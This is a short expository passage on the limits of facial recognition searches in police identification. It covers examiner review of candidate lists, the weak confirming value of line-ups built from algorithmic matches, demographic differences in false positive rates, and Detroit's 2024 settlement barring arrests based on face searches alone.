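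A human examiner is supposed to catch these errors. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), on how well people recognise low-resolution faces, treats the examiner's review as a second search, of the candidate list instead of the whole gallery. The identification is false only if the examiner chooses the wrong person as a lead. But the examiner sees the same poor image as the algorithm, and Grother and colleagues note that human reviewers also make mistakes and depend on image quality. A low similarity score can't rule anyone out, because a poor picture of the right person can also produce one.

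A line-up after the search confirms less than it may seem to, because the software has already picked the people in the database who look most like the blurred image. An innocent person picked this way is still likely to seem the closest match to a witness who compares the line-up with the same video. Phone records or a receipt from another town would be better evidence because they do not depend on appearance.

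False positive rates in searches can also differ between demographic groups by a factor of 10 or even 100, according to a NIST finding cited in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.
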